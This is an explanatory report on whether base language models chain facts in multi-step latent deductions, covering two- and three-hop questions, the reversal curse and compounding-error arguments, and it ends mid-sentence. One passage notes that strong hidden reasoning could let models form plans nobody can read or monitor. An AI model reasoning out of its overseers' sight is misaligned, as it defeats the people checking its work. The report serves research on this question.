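# Whether base language models make multi-step deductions about the world

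## What a base model is and what counts as a multi-step deduction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers first adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and a base model is a network that has had no other training. The assistants that people talk to are base models that have been trained further.

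Language models can sometimes combine two facts from different documents to infer a third. Writers disagree about how much further a base model goes. Some think it uses long chains of inference to work out hidden truths about messy real situations, because predicting what people write requires this. Others think its inferences are short, and that most of what looks like a long one is recall or correlation. "Reasoning" and "deduction" each cover several different things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others, so the dispute is hard to follow unless the terms are used carefully.

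### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The network receives the first five words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next piece of text. The penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true. If the document had said that the capital was Lyon, the same procedure would have pushed the weights towards predicting Lyon.

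*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual training text as mostly web pages, with textbooks, academic papers, code and machine-generated datasets mixed in. Some developers finish with a smaller, higher-quality selection, often of mathematics or code, and call that sub-stage mid-training. The training objective stays the same throughout, so the result is still a base model.

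Post-training changes which outputs the network is trained to produce. In instruction-tuning, developers show it pairs of an instruction and a good response, and count only the penalty on the response. In preference-tuning, they show it a better and a worse response to the same instruction, and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. They can also reward correct answers through reinforcement learning. A model that has gone through any of these is post-trained, whether it ends up as a plain assistant or as one that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

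A forward pass is one run of the network, from its input text to its probabilities for the next token. The network represents the text as numbers and processes them through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations can follow one another within a pass. To write a sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so later passes can use what the model has already written.

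### Deduction and the inferences people mostly make

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs and this thing is an A, then it is a B, and no further information will change that. Philosophers commonly divide other inferences into induction and abduction. Induction relies on observed frequencies alone. For example, if most people who live in Chelsea are rich and John lives in Chelsea, then John is probably rich. In abduction, also called inference to the best explanation, a person accepts the hypothesis that would best explain what they have observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone now sees them jogging together and concludes that they have made up. If that person then learns that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have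 money to sort out, the conclusion may no longer be reasonable, even though every original premise is still true.

Most claims about base models working out what is going on in a situation concern induction and inference to the best explanation. Physicians reason this way when they infer a disease from symptoms. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier did too when they independently proposed that an undiscovered planet, Neptune, was making Uranus stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The observations did not entail that Neptune existed, because Newton's theory could have been wrong instead.

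The difference between valid deduction and probable inference matters more as chains get longer. If the premises are true, a chain of valid deductions leads to a true conclusion however many steps it has, whereas a chain of probable inferences becomes less reliable with each step. If each step holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all the steps hold about 59 per cent of the time in a chain of five and about 35 per cent in a chain of ten. Long chains about messy situations therefore need either very strong steps or some way to check intermediate results against other evidence, so the claim that a model reasons through such chains implies that it has one or the other.

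Experimenters have good reason to prefer deductions from well-known facts, because they can look up the right answer. Success on such questions is evidence that a network can use the result of one step in the next, but only indirect evidence that it can weigh rival explanations of somebody's behaviour.

### Counting the steps

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year that Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, and that year's winner was the Spanish novelist Camilo José Cela. Answering requires recalling two stored facts, and each recall is a hop. The question never mentions 1989, which is the only link between the two facts. Researchers call such an unstated link the bridge entity. In an earlier example from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya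 and colleagues, 2024), the prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

The two premises about Swift and Cela yield their conclusion with certainty, so this is a deduction in the strict sense. But it has only one step, in which the result of one recall (1989) becomes the input to the other. Calling such questions "multi-hop reasoning" makes this easy to miss. A model could answer every two-hop question and still be unable to use a conclusion it had just reached as a premise for the next one.

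Multi-step inference in that sense starts at three hops. For example, finding the birthplace of the person who won the literature prize in the year Taylor Swift was born involves going from Swift to 1989, from 1989 to Cela, and from Cela to Iria Flavia in Galicia, which the Nobel Prize website's page *Camilo José Cela* gives as his birthplace. This chain has two bridge entities and two combinations, and the second combination uses the result of the first. If f gives the year of a person's birth, g the literature laureate of a year and h a person's birthplace, then the answer to the original question is g(f(Swift)) and the answer to the longer one is h(g(f(Swift))). In general, a question of k hops requires k recalls and k − 1 combinations.

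A chain of deduction is long only if its facts are nested, so that each recall depends on the one before. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asked language models nested questions, such as on what day of the month the Nobel literature laureate of the year "1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum" was born. That question takes three hops and a small addition, and has nearly the same form as the question about Iria Flavia. He also asked for sums of unrelated facts, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A sum of five such facts takes five recalls, but the network can do them in parallel because none depends on another. As one would expect, the models did better on the sums than on nested questions with the same number of recalls.

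### Where an inference could take place

If a model answers the three-hop question correctly, the facts could have been joined during training, inside a forward pass, or in text that the model wrote.

Multi-step deduction is easiest to recognise when the model writes out the steps. The model writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Cela won that year, then a sentence about Iria Flavia. This is written reasoning, usually called chain of thought in the literature. Each forward pass takes the sentences already written as input, so no single pass has to do more than one recall.

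If the model has to answer at once, it must combine the facts without writing out the steps. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but that reasoning appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For the Swift question, he presumes that the reasoning happens in the forward pass. The network would first retrieve 1989 and then, a few layers later, use it to retrieve Cela. Greenblatt and others call this latent reasoning.

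But the joining could also have happened earlier, during training. Evans's 2023 slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a case where one training document contains "A implies B", another contains "B implies C", and none contains "A implies C". A model might store the two statements separately and chain them when somebody asks about C. Or training might combine them, so that the finished weights already hold "A implies C". Evans imagines training one model on all three statements and another on only the first two. If the second model has deduced "A implies C", it should resemble the first in its behaviour and internal representations where that statement is concerned.

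He extends the picture to a chain from A1 to An, with each link in a different document. The number of steps the network takes to answer a question depends on which inferences it already made during training. If training has stored "A1 implies A3", a question that appears to need three hops takes only two. If training has stored "A1 implies An", the network needs only one recall, however long the chain is. A correct answer to a multi-hop question therefore does not by itself show that the network took many steps when answering, even if nobody ever wrote the conclusion down.

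Some inductive inferences are also more naturally attributed to training. For a network that sees many separate observations, the most efficient way to predict them all may be to represent the pattern behind them. Evans thinks that part of the reasoning in such cases could be said to happen during training, as the model learns to compress its data.

Evans's slides also explain why it matters in practice where the reasoning happens. If invisible reasoning is strong, models can build up new knowledge and even plans that nobody can read. They could also guess facts that developers deliberately left out of the training data. If it is weak, models depend on what people have written and on what they write down themselves, which another program can monitor.

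### Other routes to a right answer

All of this assumes that the model joined the facts. A model can also reach a right answer in several other ways, which the Swift example can illustrate.

The model may have memorised the conclusion. A web page might state that Cela won the prize in the year Swift was born, and a model trained on that page could answer the two-hop question by recalling one fact. Evans thinks the answer is "probably not memorized" but admits that researchers often cannot be sure. The primer prints the question and answer together, so a model trained on web text collected after its publication could also have learned the answer from the primer. Greenblatt removed his question sets from his public code and asked readers not to post them, to limit this kind of leak.

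The question's subject and its answer may also have appeared together often in training text, even if no document stated the conclusion. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984, the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model asked which country hosted the Games in her birth year could answer correctly without working out the year, because the name of an American actress already makes "the United States" a likely continuation. Researchers call this a shortcut. There is no obvious shortcut between Swift and Cela, since few people write about both. But the first hop, from Swift to her birth year, is unusually easy. She released an album titled *1989*, as RFK Human Rights' *Taylor Swift* records, so a great deal of text puts her name next to that year.

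A bridge that familiar can require almost no separate step. Greenblatt avoids phrases like "the 17th US president" because they appear next to the president's name so often that the network can process the phrase as if it were "Andrew Johnson". A question that nominally takes two hops is then closer to a one-hop question.

A model can also guess the right answer. If the three-hop question asked for the country of Cela's birth instead of the town, a model that had worked out his name could say "Spain" because the name sounds Spanish, without recalling where he was born. Greenblatt chose his question templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent, and he applied the same limit to the intermediate values in the chain.

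The last possibility is that the model did write out its reasoning, but where the experimenter could not see it. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that Greenblatt tested, has no setting to turn off its written reasoning. He therefore wrote the beginning of each answer himself, using a service that relays requests to the model, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. He still allows a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service didn't pass the text along. This problem can arise with post-trained models behind a company's interface, but not with a base model that experimenters run on their own machines, because they can see every token it produces.

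Experimenters can rule out both memorisation and shortcuts by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on synthetic facts, which no earlier document could have contained, and then asked questions that required combining them. However, a network may not store facts taught this way as it stores natural facts, which it learned from ordinary text in pre-training. Models succeed much less often at combining two invented facts than two natural ones, so a failure with invented facts does not establish what the network can do with natural ones.

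### Why results on post-trained models do not carry over

Greenblatt measured post-trained models, and Subramani's post on multi-hop reasoning also concerns one, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Chan and colleagues give the best reasons for caution in applying such results to the underlying base models, although they criticize the opposite practice of testing base models and drawing conclusions about language models in general.

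They argue that pre-training makes a network good at continuing text, and that a continuation need not be an attempt to answer correctly. Good textbooks, for example, deliberately include wrong solutions to explain what is wrong with them. A base model given a multiple-choice question may likewise continue with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A scoring program that reads only the letter will record a reasoning error even though the model didn't make one.

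Chan and colleagues then tested whether a base model's valid conclusions are good evidence of deduction. They gave 13 base models, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, 7,600 prompts on the pattern "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where it follows that Sam made dinner. They paired each prompt with a variant whose second sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann's lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the clause that the second sentence had not repeated, which is a valid deduction for the original prompts but a fallacy for the variants. Two simple mechanisms are enough to produce both completions, one that outputs the name that has appeared only once so far and one that copies the words that followed that name earlier.

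This is a real problem for any test whose prompt already contains the conclusion. It is less of a problem for the Swift question, because the prompt contains neither 1989 nor Cela, so the model has nothing to copy. Doubt about whether a base model is answering at all is a better reason to excuse wrong answers than to dismiss right ones. A model that was continuing some other kind of text would be unlikely to produce Iria Flavia by accident, and it certainly wouldn't get question after question right that way.

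Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between base and post-trained models is blurred, since developers often mix instructions and worked answers into pre-training data. But they argue that web text, unlike post-training data, is not selected to exclude bad reasoning. The term "base model" therefore describes the training objective and guarantees little about the data. A recent base model may have seen a great many questions with correct answers attached. Experimenters rely on this when they place several solved examples before the real question to make another correct answer the likely continuation. Chan and colleagues point out that the model may pick up only the format of the examples or how often each answer occurs in them.

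The same mismatch of objectives makes it hard to infer a base model's abilities from those of its post-trained version, though Chan and colleagues do not emphasize this. When a post-trained model answers a three-hop question correctly without writing out any steps, the ability may come from pre-training, with post-training only getting the model to answer. Or post-training may have built part of the ability by repeatedly rewarding correct answers. Both would produce the same score, so telling them apart requires comparing the same network before and after post-training, on the same questions, with a prompt that gets the base version to answer. Without that comparison, a good three-hop score shows at most that a network of that size and design can perform such a deduction, not that next-token prediction alone would have taught it to.

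## The view that base models make only short inferences

Some researchers who doubt that language models reason at length think a model only continues the text with whichever of its huge number of stored patterns fits best, and infers nothing. Others think a model can combine a couple of facts but can't build a longer chain in which each conclusion is a premise for the next.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made the best-known case for both the harsher and the milder version of this view. They supported the harsher one by concluding that models rely mostly on "shallow, rote learning rather than a deep, holistic task understanding". But they also advised people to use models for problems that require "chaining only a few compositional steps", which fits the milder one better. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, wrote that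 models generalize flexibly from information in the prompt but "often fail to use knowledge learned in the weights with the same flexibility". They set no limit on the number of steps, but if a model can't reverse a single stored fact, it seems unlikely to chain ten of them.

### Multiplication, puzzles and stored fragments

Dziri and colleagues measured how many steps a problem takes by drawing its solution as a computation graph. Each node is a value in the calculation, and arrows lead into it from the values that produce it. For 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and 6 carries over. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34. Putting 34 in front of 3 gives 343. They use the graph's depth, the length of the longest path from an input to any later value, as a proxy for the number of nested steps.

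The study used three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and what each person owns. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the highest possible sum without choosing any two that were next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

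The tests ran from January to May 2023, and nearly all the models were post-trained. The exception was LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 13 billion weights. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the models gave the right product this often:

| Model | Kind | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | post-trained | 98% | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | post-trained | 99% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
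| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | post-trained | 88% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA 13B | base | 42% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

LLaMA also solved 44 per cent of the smallest logic puzzles, which have two houses and two attributes, and none of those with four of each. On the list task it scored near zero at every length. These results are weak evidence about longer deductions because LLaMA often failed at a single step. It got only 61 per cent of single-digit products right, and those take one recall.

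Dziri and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed because they had too little training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions instead of bare answers produced the same pattern, as did continuing for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000.

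They explain this by proposing that the model matches fragments of a problem to fragments it saw in training. For each value in a test problem, they took the part of the graph that leads up to it and counted how often the same part had occurred in the training problems. The counts were considerably higher for problems that the model got right. The models also seem to have picked up regularities that give part of an answer with little computation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. When GPT-4 multiplied two five-digit numbers, it got the first and last digits right practically every time but almost never got the whole product. On problems of four digits by two, a size left out of training, 82.3 per cent of correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so those answers can hardly have come from the working.

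I find the last two results more persuasive than the count of fragments, which is correlational evidence. The model could have memorised a fragment that appears often in training, but it has also had more practice computing it.

Failure at multiplying large numbers does not rule out shorter chains of deduction. Long multiplication of two four-digit numbers takes sixteen one-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, so a model could manage three or four nested steps and still score zero.

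Arithmetic may also be a special case because of how models learn it. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that failed completely under standard training. With one extra training signal, the same network reached 99 per cent accuracy without any worked steps to imitate, and its attention patterns showed that it was storing partial products and retrieving them later. The network had therefore failed because of its training, not its design. This only partly helps the case for base models, which get no extra signal and learn only from next-token prediction. But ordinary text repeatedly states facts about people, places and dates, while it seldom spells out the intermediate values of a long multiplication, so a base model that fails at multiplication may still be able to make multi-step deductions from such facts.

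### The argument from compounding error

If each step of a chain is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, then all k steps are right with probability p^k. At p = 0.9, this is 35 per cent for ten steps and 12 per cent for twenty. To have an even chance of getting all ten steps right, a model needs a probability of about 0.933 of getting each step right. For a hundred steps, it needs about 0.993.

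Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, applied the same formula in 2023 to every token that a model writes. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a text of 100 tokens would be entirely correct about 37 per cent of the time. Dziri and colleagues worked out a version for repeated steps that leaves room for recovery. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, c the chance that a step gets back to the right value from a wrong one, and s_n the chance of being right after n steps. Then

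s_n = (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1)).

When c = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. When c is positive, s_n approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. If ε and c are both 0.1, the chance of being right after ten steps is about 0.55, and it never drops below 0.5. Dziri and colleagues (who treat c as an upper limit) assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value in a multiplication rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That is reasonable for multiplication, but in a messy factual situation a later clue can conflict with an earlier mistake and expose it, so c could be much larger.

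Researchers disagree about whether models use such clues. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model has no mechanism for detecting or correcting its drift, because it never trained on its own faulty output. This argument is strongest for base models, which learn from text that people wrote. However, people correct themselves in writing, so a base model has seen plenty of corrections. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) says that models routinely correct themselves partway through a text. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models have limited ability to correct themselves without outside feedback, and proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix.

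The assumption that errors at each step are independent is even weaker. Suppose a model never errs on nine topics out of ten and always errs on the tenth. Its average reliability per step is 0.9, but a ten-step chain that stays within one topic also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, rather than the 35 per cent expected if errors were independent.

Arbuzov and colleagues add that tokens differ in importance. They estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become rare as the text goes on. If only 9 of LeCun's 100 tokens carry a 1 per cent risk of error, the whole text is right about 91 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. Their argument is also less reassuring about long deductions than about long texts, because every step in a deduction matters and the risk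 of error still compounds across the steps.

They also point to a method in which a model writes several solutions and the majority answer wins. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, which suggests that different attempts go wrong in different places. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then fails in the same way. A model can't use voting or written correction within a single forward pass, so the argument that errors compound is stronger against latent reasoning than against written reasoning.

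### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models failed to infer "B is A" from "A is B", which is about as short as an inference can be. The team invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 base models on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, and each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The training data also included other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

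When the question presented the name and description in the same order as in training, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right description 50 per cent of the time and the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. Given the description of a person whose name had always come first in training, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and a base Llama model failed in the same way.

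They found a similar asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4, which is post-trained, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Base Llama models were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity, so a post-trained model's reluctance to discuss private individuals does not fully explain the gap.

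If "A is B" identifies one person, "B is A" follows from it with no second premise. If training doesn't produce even this inference, it seems unlikely to produce inferences of ten steps. Berglund and colleagues connect this failure to deduction, but call that a simplification. A model predicts what people would write, so it could in principle have inferred the reversed fact without giving it as an answer. The researchers also found that models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving a fact stored in the weights.

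A long chain also need not reverse any links. A model can follow the chain from Taylor Swift to 1989 to Cela to Iria Flavia if it has stored each link in the direction the question uses. The sentence "Cela won the Nobel Prize in 1989" may not be enough, because it leads from the name to the year. A list of laureates by year supplies the link from the year to the name. The reversal curse therefore makes many chains unavailable but does not show that chains in general are impossible. It could be a more serious handicap for inference to the best explanation, which often runs from an effect back to its cause. Where people have written only from cause to effect, a model may have no stored link from the effect to the cause.

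### What later work found about reversal

The training objective appears to cause the reversal curse. When a model trains on "A is B", its loss depends on how well it predicts B after A, but not on how well it predicts A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives this explanation, and Berglund and colleagues had sketched a similar one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. On a test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0.

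More ordinary training data does not completely fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare, so even the whole internet states many of them in only one order. They train the model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This helps a great deal on reversal tasks, but it does so by showing the model facts in the order that was missing.

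Language models trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't say who Bob's wife is, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced this failure by adding training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A pretrained model with a billion weights then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, up from nearly none. They also proved that a one-layer network trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score, and that adding the identity sentence gives Alice the highest score. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the network doesn't have to learn that part of the rule. The result still counts against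 the view that next-token training can only memorise, because Ma and colleagues changed neither the objective nor the network.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined whether a model that passes a reversal test has learned to reverse facts. Under plain next-token training, their models' accuracy stayed near 0 per cent, including that of the base version of Google's Gemma 3. They then trained models to restore words hidden in a passage. With this training, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4 per cent on facts about invented celebrities, and a post-trained Gemma 3 reached 45 per cent. When the models were never trained to restore the name at the start of the fact, accuracy fell back to zero.

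Inside the successful models, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries. If so, the remedy taught the models a second fact, but no general way to derive one from the other. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the models could still have a more complicated mechanism for reversing facts. But the result is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows how a model can give the same answer an inference would produce without making the inference.

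### Gao's prediction

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned this prediction into questions on Manifold, a prediction market. In *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, traders bet on whether a model would be able, by 2026, to give the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The model had to be recognisable as a transformer, the standard network design for language models. Gao wanted the question to cover models much like those of the time but with more data and computing power, so he was predicting that scale alone would not teach models to combine what they know.

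It was reasonable to expect models to fail at adding the two facts, since both can appear thousands of times in the training data without anyone adding them together. Pre-training therefore does little to teach the combination directly, though how often each fact appears may affect whether a model succeeds. A second, harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

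Greenblatt found that post-trained models of late 2025 could answer each question without writing out any steps, so both predictions failed. That counts against the harsher position, provided the models had not memorised the answers. It does not count against the milder position, because a model could answer both questions and still be unable to follow a long chain of deductions. The uranium question requires recalling two facts, which can happen in parallel, and then doing an addition. Even the harder question has only one recall that depends on the results of others.

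## The view that predicting text well requires long inferences about the world

People who expect base models to make long inferences mostly argue from the training objective rather than from test results. Training rewards a network for predicting text more accurately. People write about a world in which some events cause others, so they argue that at some point the network can only improve by working out what happened.

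Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known example in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Alan Thompson published an edited transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who committed the crime and says "that person's name is", so the next word is the name. Sutskever argues that as a network gets better at predicting words like this one, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

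The example works well because no earlier sentence states the answer, and a reader might need many steps to reach it. Unlike in the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize, the clues are all in the prompt, so the network has to recall much less. The example also requires inference to the best explanation, since clues in a novel rarely prove the answer.

But a network can get better at predicting the name without following the clues. If it gives each of six suspects a probability of one in six, its penalty is about 1.79. If it has learned that culprits in such books are seldom the obvious suspect or somebody who first appears in the last chapter, and so rules out three of the six, the penalty falls to about 1.10. Its training text may also include reviews that give away the ending. Only tests on actual detective stories, which this report discusses later with other messy situations,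 can show how much the clues improve the prediction.

Sutskever claims more broadly that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that compresses text well must learn something about the process that produced it. He mentions an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its artificial neurons came to track whether the review was positive or negative. He also points out that networks trained only on text learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue. Both are good examples of prediction teaching a network about things behind the text, but neither requires a chain of inferences. A reviewer's opinion shows in the choice of words, and people probably use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences.

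Sutskever asserted that better prediction brings better understanding, but he was much more cautious about reasoning. When Huang asked how a network could learn reasoning from prediction, Sutskever replied that reasoning isn't a very well-defined concept, that asking networks to think out loud had been extremely effective, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. He therefore left open how much reasoning a network can do without writing it down.

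### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so a model trained on human writing may need to be cleverer than the people who wrote it. ("GPT" is OpenAI's name for its language models, and he uses it for models of this kind.) Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes.

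If the page gave the primes before their product, the network would only have to multiply. The amount of inference needed to predict a text therefore depends on the order in which it presents information, as well as how hard the subject is.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers learned by running an experiment, and a news story may report something that nobody could have foreseen. People spend hours or days on text that a network has to predict with one forward pass per token. A good predictor also has to predict which mistakes a person will make, which is harder than making them. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that hears someone invent nonsense words and, perhaps after reading that person's whole social media history, gives the next one a probability of 20 per cent.

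He says that GPTs are not at that level and that they obviously won't factor large numbers. His claim is about the task, which he calls harder than "being an actual human". *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point in arguing against the idea that language models can't surpass the smartest human authors. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever also disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

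These examples refute the ceiling argument, but they are much weaker evidence that a base model makes long inferences, because the most striking ones describe problems that no network is likely to solve. For example, predicting text that took hours to write may well require a long train of thought, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and penalizing bad predictions doesn't add more.

### From the text back to what produced it

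Some writers describe a language model as a simulator. In their view, the network acts like the laws of physics, determining how a situation described in text develops, and the prompt supplies the starting situation. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* calls this a popular framing, in which one network can simulate many different characters. Supporters argue that a network trained on enough accounts of how situations unfold will learn the regularities behind all of them. It could then continue situations that nobody has written about, and would not be limited to the ability of the most capable author in its training data. They also acknowledge that training may never get that far, because some of the necessary predictions are too hard for such networks to learn or the text contains too little information.

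Most of the reasoning that this framing leads us to expect comes from running the network many times. A simulated character can reason for pages, with each sentence becoming input to later forward passes. This written reasoning gives no particular reason to think that the network reached the conclusion before the character did.

Critics of the simulator view object that models solve many problems that cannot be solved by stepping a situation forward in time, and they see no reason why this training objective should produce a simulation. Zack M. Davis answers that one can call it a "prediction objective" instead, and describes training as fitting a curve to data, which is surprisingly useful because the internet contains so much knowledge and reasoning. This is a sensible defence of prediction, but it no longer includes the part of the simulator view that would have supported long inferences,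 because a well-fitted curve can reproduce the results of people's reasoning without going through their steps.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the inferences an ideal predictor would make. It compares the training data to pictures from a camera. A camera turns part of the world into images. Similarly, part of the world becomes training data when people write about it, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. A good predictor would represent aspects of the world internally and model how they end up as text. Given a prompt, it would infer which states of the world most likely produced it, then use them to predict the next token.

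If a text says that somebody will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a prompt indicating that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. The additional fact changes which explanation seems best, as in the example of the two friends who went jogging.

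In their most ambitious example, a prompt describes a researcher starting a project, and the model predicts an account of the result a year later. To do this, the model would have to predict what the researcher did and thought in the meantime. They hope to use such predictions to speed up AI safety research.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider a model that infers where its text came from. If an exceptionally strong chess game dates from 1990, its players must have been exceptional humans, but if it dates from 2022, a computer almost certainly played it. By the same reasoning, a model might conclude that an AI wrote an unusually good research paper. If a prompt describes something very unlikely, the model might conclude that somebody made it up to get a prediction. It could take the text for its own earlier output, or even suspect that its training data came from a simulated world. They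 present these as problems that could arise with powerful predictors, and do not claim to have found a model that reasons this way about simulations.

The tests that Hubinger and colleagues ran gave mixed results. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002, which is post-trained) wrote an article about the future of AI and said at the end that an AI writer had written it. When the researchers put the words "This article was written by" at the start instead, the model named "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have inferred the author from the finished article. They add that post-training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and that those words may appear at the end of an article mainly when the author is an AI. The last explanation requires only one learned association and no inference about authorship.

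They then asked the same model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even ones it had accepted with an earlier date. Yet it accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated to July. Catching either mistake takes very little inference. The model is old and post-trained, so its failure is only weak evidence about recent base models. Still, it suggests that a model that can discuss elections and calendars may not combine that knowledge to judge where a text came from.

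Hubinger and colleagues list several accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, and concentrate on the possibility that it is a predictive model of the world. They think it implausible that a large model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. But they don't expect it to simulate everything, since more simulation brings "diminishing returns on token prediction accuracy". They expect it to model the author's immediate environment in detail and distant things more roughly.

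### The argument in three premises

The case for long inferences that these writers share, in whole or in part, has three premises:

1. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true probability of each token given the text before it.
2. For some texts, those true probabilities depend on something that only a long inference can work out.
3. Training finds a network that makes the inference.

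The average penalty, or loss, on a text of N tokens is

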